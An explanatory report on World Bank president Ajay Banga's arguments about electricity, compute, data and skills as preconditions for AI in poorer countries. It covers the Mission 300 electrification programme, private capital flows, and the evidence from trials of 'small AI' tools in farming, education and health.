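# Ajay Banga on electricity, digital infrastructure and the AI divide

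## Who Banga is and the four things they say AI needs, 2023 to 2024

Ajay Banga is the president of the World Bank Group, a development lender owned by 189 governments. Since 2024 Banga has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will do little for poorer countries unless they first have electricity, computing power, usable data and people trained to work with it. Most of these countries are short of all four. Banga worries that AI could therefore widen the AI divide, the gap between richer and poorer countries in using, hosting, building and benefiting from AI.

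Banga began his career at Nestlé in India, then worked at Pepsi, Citi and the payments company Mastercard, according to the journalist Shereen Bhan in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, reports that he was Mastercard's president and chief executive, then vice chairman of the investment firm General Atlantic, and began a five-year term at the World Bank in June 2023.

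The Bank dates from the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. Its original body, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), now lends mainly to middle-income countries. The International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) invests in private firms, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) insures investors against political risks such as expropriation. In one poor country, IDA can lend the government money for a power line, IFC can invest in a private telecoms company, and MIGA can insure that company's foreign investors. Countries can move from IDA to IBRD as they grow richer. Banga (2026), in *Remarks by World Bank Group President Ajay Banga*, counted 35 that had done so, 23 of which now give money to IDA.

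The Bank's president runs the staff but does not control the money. Under the Bank's founding articles, executive directors who represent the member governments approve loans and policies; the president chairs their meetings and votes only to break a tie. Banga could cut project preparation time from 19 months to nine, replace 153 performance measures with 22, and set public targets, but could not make donors refill IDA, and in 2024 was asking them to. In *Remarks by World Bank Group President Ajay Banga at Lowy Institute*, Banga (2024) told an Australian audience that the Bank "reflects the ambition of those on whose generosity it relies". A president also cannot set a borrowing country's phone taxes or power prices.

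### The digital summit and the Lowy remarks

The argument about AI grew out of an older one about the internet. In March 2024 the Bank held its first global digital summit in Washington, with the heads of Microsoft and the American telecoms company Verizon among the speakers. About 2.6 billion people were then offline, most of them in poorer countries, where people with a connection got slower service at higher prices. Edwards (2024), in *World Bank embraces digital transformation*, reported the Bank's estimate that people in richer countries used over 20 times as much mobile data per head as people in low-income countries, and over 1,700 times as much fixed broadband data. Banga had already promised a new vice presidency, the Bank's term for a major department, to work only on digital matters.

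Banga described building networks as only part of the job: "It's also about affordability and usability." A phone mast doesn't help a family that cannot pay for data, or someone who has a connection but no use for it. Asked whether the Bank should put digital projects ahead of the 600 million Africans without electricity, Banga answered that "there is no tradeoff", because the two kinds of work reach different people. Those 600 million need power, another 1.5 billion have power but no internet, and a further group is online but gets little from it.

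That is a fair answer about whom to serve, but it is weaker on budgets, because a government that borrows for fibre-optic cable has less room to borrow for a grid. Banga came closer to admitting this two years later, when he said policymakers have competing priorities and have to make tradeoffs. Alan Gelb of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, welcomed the new emphasis but told Edwards that the Bank should systematically monitor whether its digital projects made services easier, cheaper and more efficient.

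AI was a side issue at the summit but a central one when Banga spoke at the Lowy Institute on 10 September 2024. The prepared speech covers the Bank's reforms, climate, IDA and jobs but does not mention AI, so the AI remarks evidently came in the discussion with the institute's director, Michael Fullilove, and the audience. Johnston reported them in *Emerging markets could miss out on AI wins*, for the Australian news agency AAP. Banga said that making the most of AI takes computing power, abundant electricity, data "kept in its simplest form" and a workforce able to manipulate that data, and that most emerging markets had none of the four. Banga said people should therefore ask whether AI would make the fight against inequality "easier or tougher".

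Banga left that question open, and also said he was "greatly excited" about uses in healthcare and other fields. The worry arises because the four inputs are complements, so a country with plenty of engineers but no reliable power gets little from the engineers. If AI raises output mostly where all four are present, and they are present mostly in rich countries, then rich countries pull further ahead. This argument is incomplete because it assumes that a country has to have the inputs at home, and how far that holds depends on what the country wants to do with AI.

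### What each input does

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train the model, a developer runs huge quantities of text or images through it and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. When someone later sends the trained model a question or a photograph, it computes a response without changing the parameters.

Compute is the processing power for both jobs. It comes mostly from specialised chips, which companies keep in data centres: buildings full of servers that store data and run software, and that draw a large and steady supply of power. Engineers have a rule of thumb for how much compute a standard language model takes. With N parameters and D tokens (word fragments) of training text,

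training ≈ 6 × N × D operations

and processing or producing T tokens in use takes about 2 × N × T. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Training it takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a 500-token answer takes about 7 × 10¹³. The training run costs as much compute as 90 billion answers. A single answer is therefore trivial by comparison, although a service that gives a billion answers a day will match the training run in three months. A model with one billion parameters needs a seventieth of the compute per answer, which is why some small models can run on a phone.

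AI needs electricity at two very different scales. In a data centre, ten thousand 700-watt chips draw seven megawatts before cooling, day and night, for as long as training lasts. A farmer or nurse using AI needs enough power to charge a phone, plus a working mobile mast nearby. The phrase "abundant electricity" fits the data centre's needs but overstates those of the farmer or nurse.

Data is also needed for both training and use. A model learns from its training data, so a language with little written material online tends to get a worse model. In use, the data is whatever the model has to work on, such as a patient's history or a list of local crop prices. "Simplest form" most naturally means clean, consistent records that a computer can read, and many clinics and ministries still keep theirs on paper. Training a model takes a fairly small number of highly specialised researchers and engineers,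 while using one takes programmers who can build a product around it and far more workers who can tell when its answer is wrong.

A developer who trains a large model has to bring all four together, but a user can rely on chips and a power supply on another continent. *From Divide to Delivery*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, accordingly focuses on the domestic effects of lacking compute, energy and connectivity, which are that countries cannot build their own models or process their own data at home. Banga's list explains why few countries can build or host large models better than it explains who can use one. Whether a country needs its own compute to benefit from AI became a separate dispute in 2026.

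### The same list, a different conclusion

Banga kept the list. At the Bank's 2025 digital summit it appeared only in outline, as a question about whether countries have "the right skills and infrastructure". The fuller version that day came from James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, in a conversation that the company published as Google's *Creating Digital Pathways for All* (2025). Manyika named compute, data, electricity, connectivity and skills, along with local entrepreneurs and helpful policy. Manyika also named access to the models themselves, which Banga's list does not include. A country can have power, chips and engineers and still depend on a foreign company's willingness to sell it a service. (Google, it should be said, sells much of what Manyika listed.)

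In January 2026 Banga was at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where NL4WorldBank's *REPLAY* (2026) places a public session on jobs on 21 January. On the sidelines, Banga again listed all four needs, telling the Indian broadcaster NDTV that large language models take a lot of computing power and electricity, massive data and skilled people. Outside the developed world, Banga said, "very few countries have that combination", with India and China as possible exceptions. In 2024 Banga had followed the list with the question about inequality, but this time Banga recommended that India embrace "small AI", Banga's name for cheap tools that do one local job on ordinary devices. If the discussion stayed fixed on large Western systems, Banga said, "we will lose the hearts and minds of emerging markets".

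Banga gave the longest version of this list at a technology summit in Singapore, which Daily Excelsior's *World Bank chief backs ‘Small AI’ for farmers, rural communities* (2026) dates to 21 May 2026. In the transcript, the World Bank's *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*, Banga lists computing power, electricity and data, adding "lots of it" to each, and then people who know how to use these things. Banga adds that power is a problem even in the developed world.

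Banga also gave a reason why a country might need the inputs at home, which was missing from the reported remarks of 2024. Banga expects governments to start treating data as a matter of national security, whereas the usual assumption, Banga said, is that data will always flow freely across borders, so that companies in five countries can serve all the others. If governments treat data this way, a country that relies on foreign data centres could lose the service, or have to choose between the service and its own rules. In Singapore, Banga gave no evidence for this forecast.

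Banga shortened the list to one sentence at the joint annual meetings of the Bank and the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok in October 2026. On 16 October, Banga told the Bank's governors that "Big AI" takes computing power, energy, data and specialised skills, which put the most advanced models "beyond many developing countries' immediate reach". The word "immediate" makes this milder than the Lowy version. The sentence introduces the practical kind of AI that the Bank wants to spread, in a passage on how technology amplifies the Bank's work. Four days earlier, Banga had told a panel that the issue in emerging markets was applications for schools, clinics and small farms, not large language models. The Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026) reported from the panel that Banga credited the term "small AI" to meetings of the Jobs Council, a group of outside experts that advises the Bank.

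The worry had also changed. Banga said the greater danger for developing economies may be that they adopt AI too slowly to create new jobs and growth, in remarks reported in China Daily's *AI can help bridge digital gap* (2026). The concerns of the Bank's staff had changed in the same way. They asked "will AI narrow global divides, or widen them?" in the World Bank's April brief, *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). This is close to the Lowy question, and they went straight on to describe what the Bank was doing about it.

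Between 2024 and 2026 Banga began discussing a different kind of AI, but he did not report that the four shortages had eased. The change is reasonable for a lender, which has to finance something, but it does not answer the Lowy question. Inequality between countries could grow even if everyone is better off, because firms in rich countries may gain more from large tools than farmers in poor countries gain from small ones.

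Funding is another difficulty. Banga's plan relies heavily on private capital mobilisation, the private investment that a development bank attracts alongside its own. By Banga's figures, this reached $112 billion in the Bank's latest financial year, about three times the 2022 level. In low-income countries, where the shortages are worst, it stayed at roughly $3 billion.

### The Bank's "Four Cs"

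The Bank has a list of its own. In the *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, which came out that November, the World Bank told countries to invest in four things:

- Connectivity: affordable, reliable internet access. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, in low-income countries 27%.
- Compute: computing resources, which the Bank measures here by data centre capacity. Middle- and low-income countries together hold 23% of the world's.
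- Context: AI that fits local languages, data and conditions, when most training data is still in English.
- Competency: everything from basic digital literacy to advanced skills. Fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries have the basic skills, against 66% in high-income ones.

Overall, the Bank's list is more about what people need to use AI than what a country needs to run it, which is the focus of Banga's list. Both include compute. The Bank's "context" covers Banga's "data" but is broader, because a country could have excellent records and still find that no model handles its main language well. "Competency" is also broader than the skill Banga described at the Lowy Institute. He spoke of a workforce that can manipulate data, while the Bank also includes ordinary people's ability to find and understand an app.

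That difference explains why connectivity is missing from Banga's four. A company training a model needs fast links inside its data centre, and rural broadband makes no difference to it. For someone using a model that runs abroad, the connection matters more than any of the four. A government that worked from Banga's list alone might build a power plant and a data centre, then find that most citizens could not afford the connection they needed to use either local or foreign services. Banga plainly knows this, having stressed affordability in March 2024. In Singapore, Banga described the Bank's digital strategy as access, affordability, the surrounding ecosystem and AI, and complained that most governments in emerging markets tax handsets and data plans for revenue. Banga's wider programme therefore covers connectivity, but people repeat the list rather than the programme.

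The Bank's omission of electricity has the opposite effect. Counting power under compute or connectivity, because servers and phone masts both run on it, makes it look like a cost for data centre and telecoms companies to manage, when hundreds of millions of people have no electricity at home. A ministry could work through all four Cs without talking to the power utility. In Singapore the moderator, Christine Tan, pointed out that 600 million Africans still had no electricity and that small AI applications need it as much as large ones do. Banga agreed, said infrastructure has to come first, and recalled asking a conference how people planned to charge a phone by "connecting it to the sky with your finger". The Bank's answer was its promise, with the African Development Bank, to bring electricity to 300 million people in Africa by 2030.

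## Mission 300: electricity for 300 million Africans, 2024 to 2026

Banga puts electricity first because little else on his list of priorities works without it. Mission 300 is the promise to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by the end of 2030. Banga said in Singapore that reaching that number would "change everything". According to the World Bank's *FAQ* on the programme, 560 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had no electricity in 2024.

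### How the programme works

The World Bank and the African Development Bank (AfDB), a separate lender owned by African and other governments, launched Mission 300 in April 2024 at the spring meetings in Washington. The World Bank committed to bringing electricity to 250 million people, and the AfDB to 50 million. African heads of state endorsed the plan in January 2025 at a summit in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania.

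The two banks mostly lend, give grants and insure investors, while utilities and private companies install the wires and solar panels. Governments promise to fix whatever has been slowing those companies down, and each sets out its promises in a National Energy Compact, a published plan of reforms, targets and investments. By July 2026, 36 countries had one. In Ethiopia, reforms made a grid connection cheaper, and 4.6 million people have gained electricity under the programme, according to the World Bank's *Under Mission 300, A New Way of Doing Business* (2026).

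Compacts are only promises, so the programme also pays for delivery units, teams of national experts who follow up with ministries, utilities and investors. Andrew Herscowitz runs the Mission 300 Accelerator, an office inside the Rockefeller Foundation that supports these units. He told the Daily Maverick, a South African news site, that the units bring together officials from energy and finance ministries and report to heads of state. The delays they deal with often have mundane causes, such as a missing study or slow paperwork. By July 2026 the partners had funded support for 16 units, fewer than half the number of compacts.

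The World Bank expects about half of the 300 million to get power from the grid. The rest would get it from their own rooftop solar systems or from mini-grids, which are small local networks that often run on solar panels and batteries. Because of this mix, the programme does not need a matching increase in the power supply of national grids, and people it counts as connected can have very different amounts of electricity.

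Lenders had pledged over $50 billion by July 2026. The World Bank had committed $10.4 billion to specific projects and the AfDB $9 billion, including what other lenders put into the same projects, so the two banks' approvals were less than two-fifths of the pledges. The programme aims to raise at least $90 billion from public and private sources, according to *World Bank Plan Electrifies 50 Million Africans in Two Years* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Energy Connects. After a first look at the 36 compacts, the World Bank concluded that about half of the financing would have to come from private investors.

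### Fifty million in three years

The World Bank's blog post *Mission 300* put the total for the bank's own projects at 32 million people in late 2025. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Mission 300* factsheet put the total for the whole programme at about 44 million in March 2026. On 16 June the two banks announced that the programme had passed 50 million people, in 40 countries. Tanzania, Ethiopia and Nigeria account for a third of those people. In late September the newsletter Africa Confidential still reported "more than 50 million" in *Electricity drive confronts financing gap* (2026).

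It is unclear whether the 50 million includes the AfDB's share. In April, Banga told an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that Mission 300 would reach 50 million people by June. He added that "we're not even counting their numbers", according to the Atlantic Council's transcript. The World Bank's transcript of the event has almost the same words, but with a note that the passage is unclear and may be a "hallucination", presumably an error by transcription software. Banga probably did say it, since the two transcripts agree on the substance.

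The June announcement suggests the opposite, because the two banks made it jointly and credited the whole programme. Jambo Africa Online reported that the AfDB's own tracker showed 5.2 million people connected when it went online. Adding those to the 50 million makes about 55 million, the number Edward Borgstein, an adviser at a partner organisation, gave South Africa Today. He may have had a later total. Either way, the AfDB's share is too small to change the figures much.

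The banks began counting on 1 July 2023, so the first 50 million took about three years. The other 250 million would have to follow in the four and a half years from July 2026 to December 2030:

50 million ÷ 3 years ≈ 17 million a year so far

250 million ÷ 4.5 years ≈ 56 million a year from now on

The average pace therefore has to more than triple. (With the AfDB's 5.2 million on top, the programme would need 54 million a year instead of 56 million.)

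The banks emphasise that Mission 300 is now connecting people at nearly double its initial pace. That is real progress, but it is still far too slow to reach 300 million people by the end of 2030. If the pace rose steadily over the three years, it went from about 11 million people a year to about 22 million by June 2026. If it stayed at 22 million, the total would be 150 million at the end of 2030, half the goal. To reach 300 million through steady growth, the programme would have to be connecting almost 90 million people a year by then.

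A better argument for the target is that many projects have yet to deliver. In late 2025 the World Bank expected its approved and planned projects to connect another 157 million people, on top of the 32 million already connected. That would bring it to 189 million of its 250 million target, and the Rockefeller Foundation pointed out that the Bank still had to find projects for the other 61 million. The AfDB expected its current projects to connect 35 million more people, which would leave it about 10 million short of its own target. Together, the two banks' completed and expected connections came to about 229 million of the 300 million.

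These are forecasts, and some are firmer than others. The World Bank bases its forecasts for approved projects on how its energy projects have performed, according to its *Mission 300 Progress Portal*, but the total also includes projects it has not yet approved. The Rockefeller Foundation expects connections to rise sharply by 2028, as projects approved in 2025 and 2026 begin connecting people. That is plausible, but it leaves little time to recover from delays. The missing projects also need approval soon, because large power projects take years to connect anyone. The AfDB expected to approve projects for up to 15 million more people during 2026, according to *World Bank and AfDB Expand Power Investment Program* (Africa.com, July 2026).

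### What counts as a connection

The banks count new household connections and multiply them by the country's official average household size. If the average household has five people, ten million connections count as 50 million people. Utilities, companies and government agencies report the connections, and the banks verify them. In some projects, an independent agency also phones or visits a sample of homes. The banks exclude solar lanterns, informal connections and new meters for homes that already had power. Herscowitz describes the 50 million as "people who have flipped the switch", rather than people a project has promised to reach.

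The count includes results from projects that the banks approved before Mission 300 existed, and it starts nine months before the launch. The World Bank says this does not inflate the numbers, because it counts only connections made within the period. In a joint brief reported in Xinhua's *Over 50 mln Africans connected to electricity under continental power access program* (2026), the two banks also argued that new projects alone could not reach 300 million people by 2030. Counting this way is reasonable for tracking how many people got power, but it is a poor measure of what Mission 300 added, because older projects would have covered many of these people anyway. Comparisons with the earlier pace are more informative. In Tanzania, where 7.5 million people have gained power, the banks report that the yearly pace is five times what it was before the programme.

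The total also leaves out population growth. The Rockefeller Foundation acknowledges in its factsheet that the population is growing faster than the number of connections. If the 560 million people without power increased by 2.5% a year, roughly the growth rate of sub-Saharan Africa's population, there would be 14 million more of them each year. Connecting 17 million a year would then cut the number without power by only 3 million, not counting connections made outside the programme. For the same reason, connecting 300 million people by 2030 would leave far more than 260 million without electricity.

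Mission 300's biggest weakness is its minimum level of service. The World Bank ranks electricity access in tiers from 0 to 5, and Mission 300 counts a household once it reaches Tier 1, which means at least four hours of electricity a day. *Beyond Connections* (Bhatia and Angelou, 2015), which set out the tiers for the Bank, puts the minimum for Tier 1 at 3 watts of power and 12 watt-hours a day, enough for a task light and phone charging. A fan requires Tier 2, which starts at 50 watts.

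Banga has set a much higher standard. At the Atlantic Council, Banga said that "one light and one fan" is a humanitarian use of electricity, important but not productive. Banga said people need enough power to open a business, such as a hair salon, a computer shop or a chicken hatchery. A hair dryer draws over a thousand watts. A household can count towards Mission 300 with less electricity than one light and one fan use. Yet in Singapore a month later, Banga described the goal as reaching 300 million people with "productive electricity" and said that the programme had "done 50 already".

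Many of the 50 million surely have more than the minimum, particularly those on the grid, but the headline total counts them together with people who have a small solar kit. The Bank also tracks power for businesses, clinics and schools, but doesn't count these towards the 300 million. The low minimum matters more for jobs than for using AI, which at its simplest takes a charged phone and a signal.

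### What electricity does for poor households

Economists have tested whether a connection makes poor households better off, and the results are mostly discouraging. The best-known experiment, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram's *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020), covered 150 rural communities in western Kenya where the grid was close by but most homes had no connection. Households in half of the communities faced the usual price of about $398, and the researchers randomly assigned a lower price to each of the other communities. Nearly every household offered a free connection accepted it, but only about a quarter of those offered one for $171 paid for it, as did about 7% of those offered one for $284.

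Connecting everyone in a community cost about $658 per household. The researchers estimated from what people were willing to pay that a connection was worth only about $147 to the average household. Roughly 16 and 32 months after the connections, the newly connected households were using very little electricity, and the researchers found no meaningful effect on their economic situation, health or education.

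Burlig and Preonas reached a similar result on a much larger scale in *Out of the Darkness and Into the Light?*, first circulated in 2016. They studied India's national electrification programme, which reached over 400,000 villages. At first the programme included only places with at least 300 people, so they compared villages just above that threshold with otherwise similar villages just below it. Satellite images showed that the villages above the threshold became brighter at night. But a few years later those villages were hardly better off, and the researchers could rule out more than modest average gains in employment, assets, schooling and other measures. In a later version, they found that electrification was worth its cost in villages of around 2,000 people, but not in the smallest ones.

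Both studies are about the grid, which usually provides far more than Tier 1. *A First Step up the Energy Ladder?* (2017), by Grimm, Munyehirwe and colleagues, reports an experiment with basic solar in Rwanda. Randomly chosen households received small kits that barely met the minimum for modern energy access. The families spent less on energy and found daily tasks easier, but most could not have afforded a kit without help. These gains are worthwhile for a poor family, but they are closer to what Banga calls humanitarian use.

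Electricity may be worth more to households than the low demand suggests. A household that cannot borrow may be unwilling to pay $171 for something worth much more to it over ten years. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram mention credit, unreliable supply and red tape as possible reasons for the low demand. They also did not follow households for long. Dinkelman's *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (2011) found that women's employment in rural South Africa rose by about nine percentage points within five years of electrification, apparently because appliances freed women from some housework and let them start small businesses.

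A common reply to the discouraging studies is that electricity brings economic benefits when people also have machines to run on it, money to buy the machines and customers for what they make. The difference between large and small Indian villages is consistent with this, since larger villages have more businesses and customers. Woochong Um, who heads the Global Energy Alliance for People and Planet, a Mission 300 partner, made much the same point to the Daily Maverick, using a farmer's refrigerator as an example. Mission 300 does include some investment of this kind, for instance in equipment for businesses that women run, but this investment doesn't count toward its main target. A bank that adds a grain mill to a village project spends more money and connects the same number of people, so a team that is behind on its target has a reason to leave the mill out.

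### Where the private money goes

Mission 300 relies on private investors for much of its funding. The tripling of the Bank's private capital mobilisation since 2022, from $35 billion to $112 billion, covers every sector and region. The World Bank (2026) broke down most of that by the income level of the receiving countries:

| Countries | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-middle-income | $12 billion | $50 billion |
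| Lower-middle-income | $14 billion | $37 billion |
| Low-income | about $3 billion | about $3 billion |

Low-income countries' share of the total therefore fell from about 9% to under 3%. The amount for Africa as a whole rose from about $9 billion to $22 billion, but most of the increase must have gone to its middle-income countries.

On 27 October 2026 Banga told the American broadcaster CNBC that the availability of capital for emerging markets was "not really an issue", according to EconoTimes' *World Bank's Banga Sees Less AI Funding Hesitation in Emerging Markets* (2026). At the time, AI companies were borrowing and raising so much money that they were pushing up its cost for everyone (Stenlund, *Världsbankschefen*, 2026). Banga argued that investors have doubts about AI companies' business models and about AI firms financing one another, but not about roads and bridges in emerging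 markets.

For countries like India or Brazil that may well be right. For low-income countries it clashes with what Banga had said eleven days earlier in Bangkok, when he called the flat $3 billion "our challenge". The two remarks are compatible if the world has plenty of capital but investors will not put it into the poorest countries, which is roughly the Bank's official position. In a paper for its governors, the Development Committee's *Private Capital Mobilization and Jobs* (2026), the Bank estimated that pension funds and other institutions hold about $280 trillion. It blamed the lack of investment on unpredictable policy, currency risk and a shortage of large enough projects. Even so, capital is a problem for a power company in Malawi that cannot raise it.

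Bodo Ellmers argues in *The private turn* (Global Policy Forum Europe, 2026) that the Bank's own priorities are part of the cause. He writes that staff under pressure to raise the total look for big deals, which exist mainly in larger and richer countries. The figures are consistent with this but do not prove it, since investors avoided the poorest countries before Banga arrived. Ellmers also expects the private money to be expensive and to leave borrowers with heavy payments for decades. Banga told CNBC that this capital does not go to governments, which eases worries about public debt. But a private power plant often sells to a state utility under a long contract, and if customers cannot pay enough to cover it, the government may have to.

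Africa Confidential sees a similar pattern within Mission 300, where progress has favoured governments that lenders consider a good risk over those whose people most lack electricity. In Singapore, Banga said that no investor will keep putting money into a country without basic infrastructure, and that as a chief executive he would have taken the money elsewhere. But Mission 300 needs private investors to pay for about half of that infrastructure.

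Public money therefore has to come first, and in the poorest places it may have to cover most of the cost. Herscowitz called it unrealistic to expect rural electrification at commercial interest rates, and said many households cannot afford even a small solar system. Banga accepted in Bangkok that grants and cheap loans would remain essential where needs and risks are greatest. The Bank provides these mainly through IDA, for which it raised $24 billion from donors in the latest round, enough to provide about four times as much to poor countries. But IDA also has to pay for schools, clinics and water, and other donors are cutting back. African Business' *50 million a year need electricity access to reach Mission 300 goal* (2026) notes that the United States effectively closed its aid agency in 2025.

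## Small AI, internet access and digital public infrastructure, from late 2025

A family that gets electricity through Mission 300 still needs a phone, an affordable connection and a useful service before AI can do anything for it. In mid-October 2025, the week in which Harris (2025), in *World Bank Chief ‘Not Certain’ Developing Nations Can Leapfrog With AI*, places the exchange, Banga faced the question of whether developing countries could leapfrog with AI, meaning skip a stage that richer countries went through. Many Africans did this with mobile money, when they began sending payments by phone without ever having had a bank account. Banga replied: "I'm not certain that is completely clear to me." Shareef, in *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*, called this the most honest remark about AI from a development leader in years. (Shareef is a former minister of state for technology in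 the Maldives.)

A month earlier, Sangbu Kim and Christine Zhenwei Qiang of the Bank's digital staff had sounded surer, writing on the World Bank blog that small AI helps developing countries "leapfrog traditional barriers". International Monetary Fund head Kristalina Georgieva also compared AI with mobile payments, though Reuters reported the comparison alongside the need for more electricity.

Banga's doubt seems right for big AI. Mobile money spread quickly because local shopkeepers could do the work of bank branches, but nothing similar can replace a data centre's power supply. Banga proposes small AI as a way to avoid this problem, and others at the Bank soon took the same position. In a speech on 28 October, the World Bank (2025) said that developing economies could benefit from AI, but that big and small AI had different requirements. In *A World Bank expert thinks countries should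 leverage ‘small AI’*, Gordon (2025) reported that Mahesh Uttamchandani, one of the Bank's regional digital directors, similarly advised countries to use small AI and not to compete with the biggest technology companies.

### What counts as small AI

Kim and Qiang described small AI as affordable, accessible and specific to its context, learning from smaller datasets and running on everyday phones or laptops. By July 2026, in the World Bank's *Small AI, big bets*, Kim and Jonathan Nagao defined it more by its use, as AI built for one task, in local languages, that copes with limited energy and intermittent internet. They no longer mentioned smaller datasets or running on the user's own device. Banga used a narrower definition at Columbia University in autumn 2026, calling small AI "predictive tools" and contrasting it with large language models and generative AI.

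The difference matters because two apps that look alike can need very different infrastructure. To build a simple leaf-disease detector, engineers train a small model on thousands of labelled photographs. The model then scores each new photograph for every disease on a fixed list. It can fit on a cheap phone and work without a signal, which saves farmers money where mobile data is expensive, as the World Bank argues in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. But it cannot discuss what to plant next year. An app that can discuss this in Hindi usually sends the question to a large model in a data centre, perhaps in another country.

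The second app seems small only to the user. It would hardly fit the Bank's 2025 definition or Banga's, but it fits the 2026 one if it tolerates a weak connection. Tools of this kind are common. Google's *Powering India's AI Progress* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the company's large models, as part of HealthVaani, an assistant for Indian community health workers. Farmer.Chat, an advice service included in a World Bank factsheet on agriculture, has used tools from OpenAI.

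### The farmer and the nurse

Banga's favourite example comes from Uttar Pradesh, an Indian state of 240 million people. IANS's *AI can empower India's farmers, says World Bank chief* (2026) gives the fullest version. A woman who cannot read, a member of a farmers' cooperative, speaks into a 3G phone and points its camera at the back of a diseased leaf. An AI tool identifies the disease and an insecticide that the cooperative sells for 25 rupees, roughly 30 US cents. She presses a button to buy it.

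Such a tool would fill a gap, since most countries have only one agricultural adviser for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. But the cooperative also has to stock and deliver the product, and the advice has to be right. Insecticide kills insects, while most leaf diseases come from fungi, bacteria or viruses, though Banga was probably speaking loosely. An app that sells what it recommends also gives its operator a reason to recommend a purchase.

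At Davos in January 2026, Banga told NDTV that the tool runs "on phones with local compute". The part that recognises leaves may do so, but the wider platform seems to depend on the kind of model that Banga contrasts with small AI. The platform is part of UP-AGREES, a $325.1 million farm project in the state that the Bank is financing and that the World Bank (2024) expects to benefit one million producers. The World Bank (2026) describes the platform, which it is developing with Google and others, as small AI for basic smartphones and slow networks. However, according to Digital Watch's *Uttar Pradesh partners with Google Cloud to revolutionise agriculture*, the state's open agricultural network runs on Gemini, and Elets eGov's *Uttar Pradesh Government and Google* calls the arrangement a generative AI partnership.

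The project also seems to be at an early stage. Banga said in Singapore that "we've seen this work", but *From Science to Scale* (2026), from IRRI, the rice research institute that advises the project, quotes a state official working on it, Pratyush Pandey, who in August 2026 still described a single platform for prices, forecasts and expert advice as "our goal". The Bank reports that one farmer's rice yield more than doubled, but she credits a new planting method, not AI.

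India already has many farm apps. Sirsikar, Mohan and Pradhan argue in *From Pilots to Proof* (2026) that people should judge these apps by farmers' decisions. Vincent Martin of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization similarly said in its *AI for Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that farming lacks deployment, not innovation.

Banga's second example is a rural clinic in Indonesia with a nurse, a diagnostic worker and a midwife but no doctor. When a patient has a rash that the nurse cannot identify, the nurse photographs it and sends the photo to a doctor who covers ten clinics. The doctor puts the photo into a simple AI app that runs on local equipment. The nurse then hears either that the rash is eczema and needs an ointment, or that the patient should go to a regional hospital in 14 days.

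This is a safer design than the farmer's, because a doctor sees the result before anyone acts on it. It also limits what the AI can do for the clinics, since all ten still have to wait for the same doctor. Banga said the Bank had done this with the Indonesian government, but gave no figures on accuracy or patients. Accuracy in other countries is a poor guide to accuracy in Indonesia. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou et al., 2022) found that several skin-disease models performed worse on dark skin than on light skin.

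### What trials have found

The Bank most often cites Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp that students in Ghana use, as evidence for small AI. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of about 1,000 students in 11 schools. Students in some of the schools used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week on top of their normal lessons. After eight months their scores had risen by 0.37 standard deviations more than those of the other students. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile, and the researchers equated it with an extra year of learning.

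The researchers called their evaluation of Rori preliminary. It covered only 11 schools, so one or two unusually good ones could have affected the result. The students who used Rori also got an extra hour of maths a week, so ordinary worksheets might have produced some of the gain. In the World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026), a Bank specialist attributed the same gain to an hour a day, several times the amount in the study. The widely quoted price of $5 covers adding another student but excludes the cost of setting up the programme. Still, Rori is a good example of small AI in the original sense, because it taught mostly through some 500 short pre-written lessons and so did not need a large model to produce the maths.

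The Bank's own trial in Nigeria tested a large model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which students used through Microsoft Copilot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for first-year senior secondary students at nine public schools in Benin City. The researchers randomly offered some of the students who had signed up places in a six-week after-school English programme, where they used Copilot in computer rooms with a teacher's guidance. Students offered a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who were not. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the difference was 0.31.

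The researchers equated these gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is high partly because students there learn little in an ordinary year. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of teachers, computers, additional time and AI. It is good evidence that this package works, but weaker evidence for giving students a chatbot alone. Students who started out stronger gained more.

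In Kenya the gains were even more unequal. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners. About half, chosen at random, received a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the rest received a standard business guide. The adviser made no difference to average revenue and profit over five months. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. The researchers suggested that struggling owners asked about harder problems. An adviser that gives plausible answers may harm owners who cannot tell which answers suit their business.

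The nearest thing to a test of the Indonesian example took place in Nairobi. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had a GPT-4o assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. The study found no clear difference in how patients recovered. OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the research.

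The best evidence on AI that runs entirely on a phone concerns accuracy. Kim and Qiang cite Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop diseases from photographs without continuous internet access. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model* (Mrisho et al., 2020) reports that, in tests on cassava in East Africa, Nuru identified symptoms correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40 to 58% for agricultural advisers and 18 to 31% for farmers. Checking six leaves per plant raised its accuracy to between 74 and 88%. These results strongly support Banga's leaf example, but the study did not measure whether farmers harvested or earned more.

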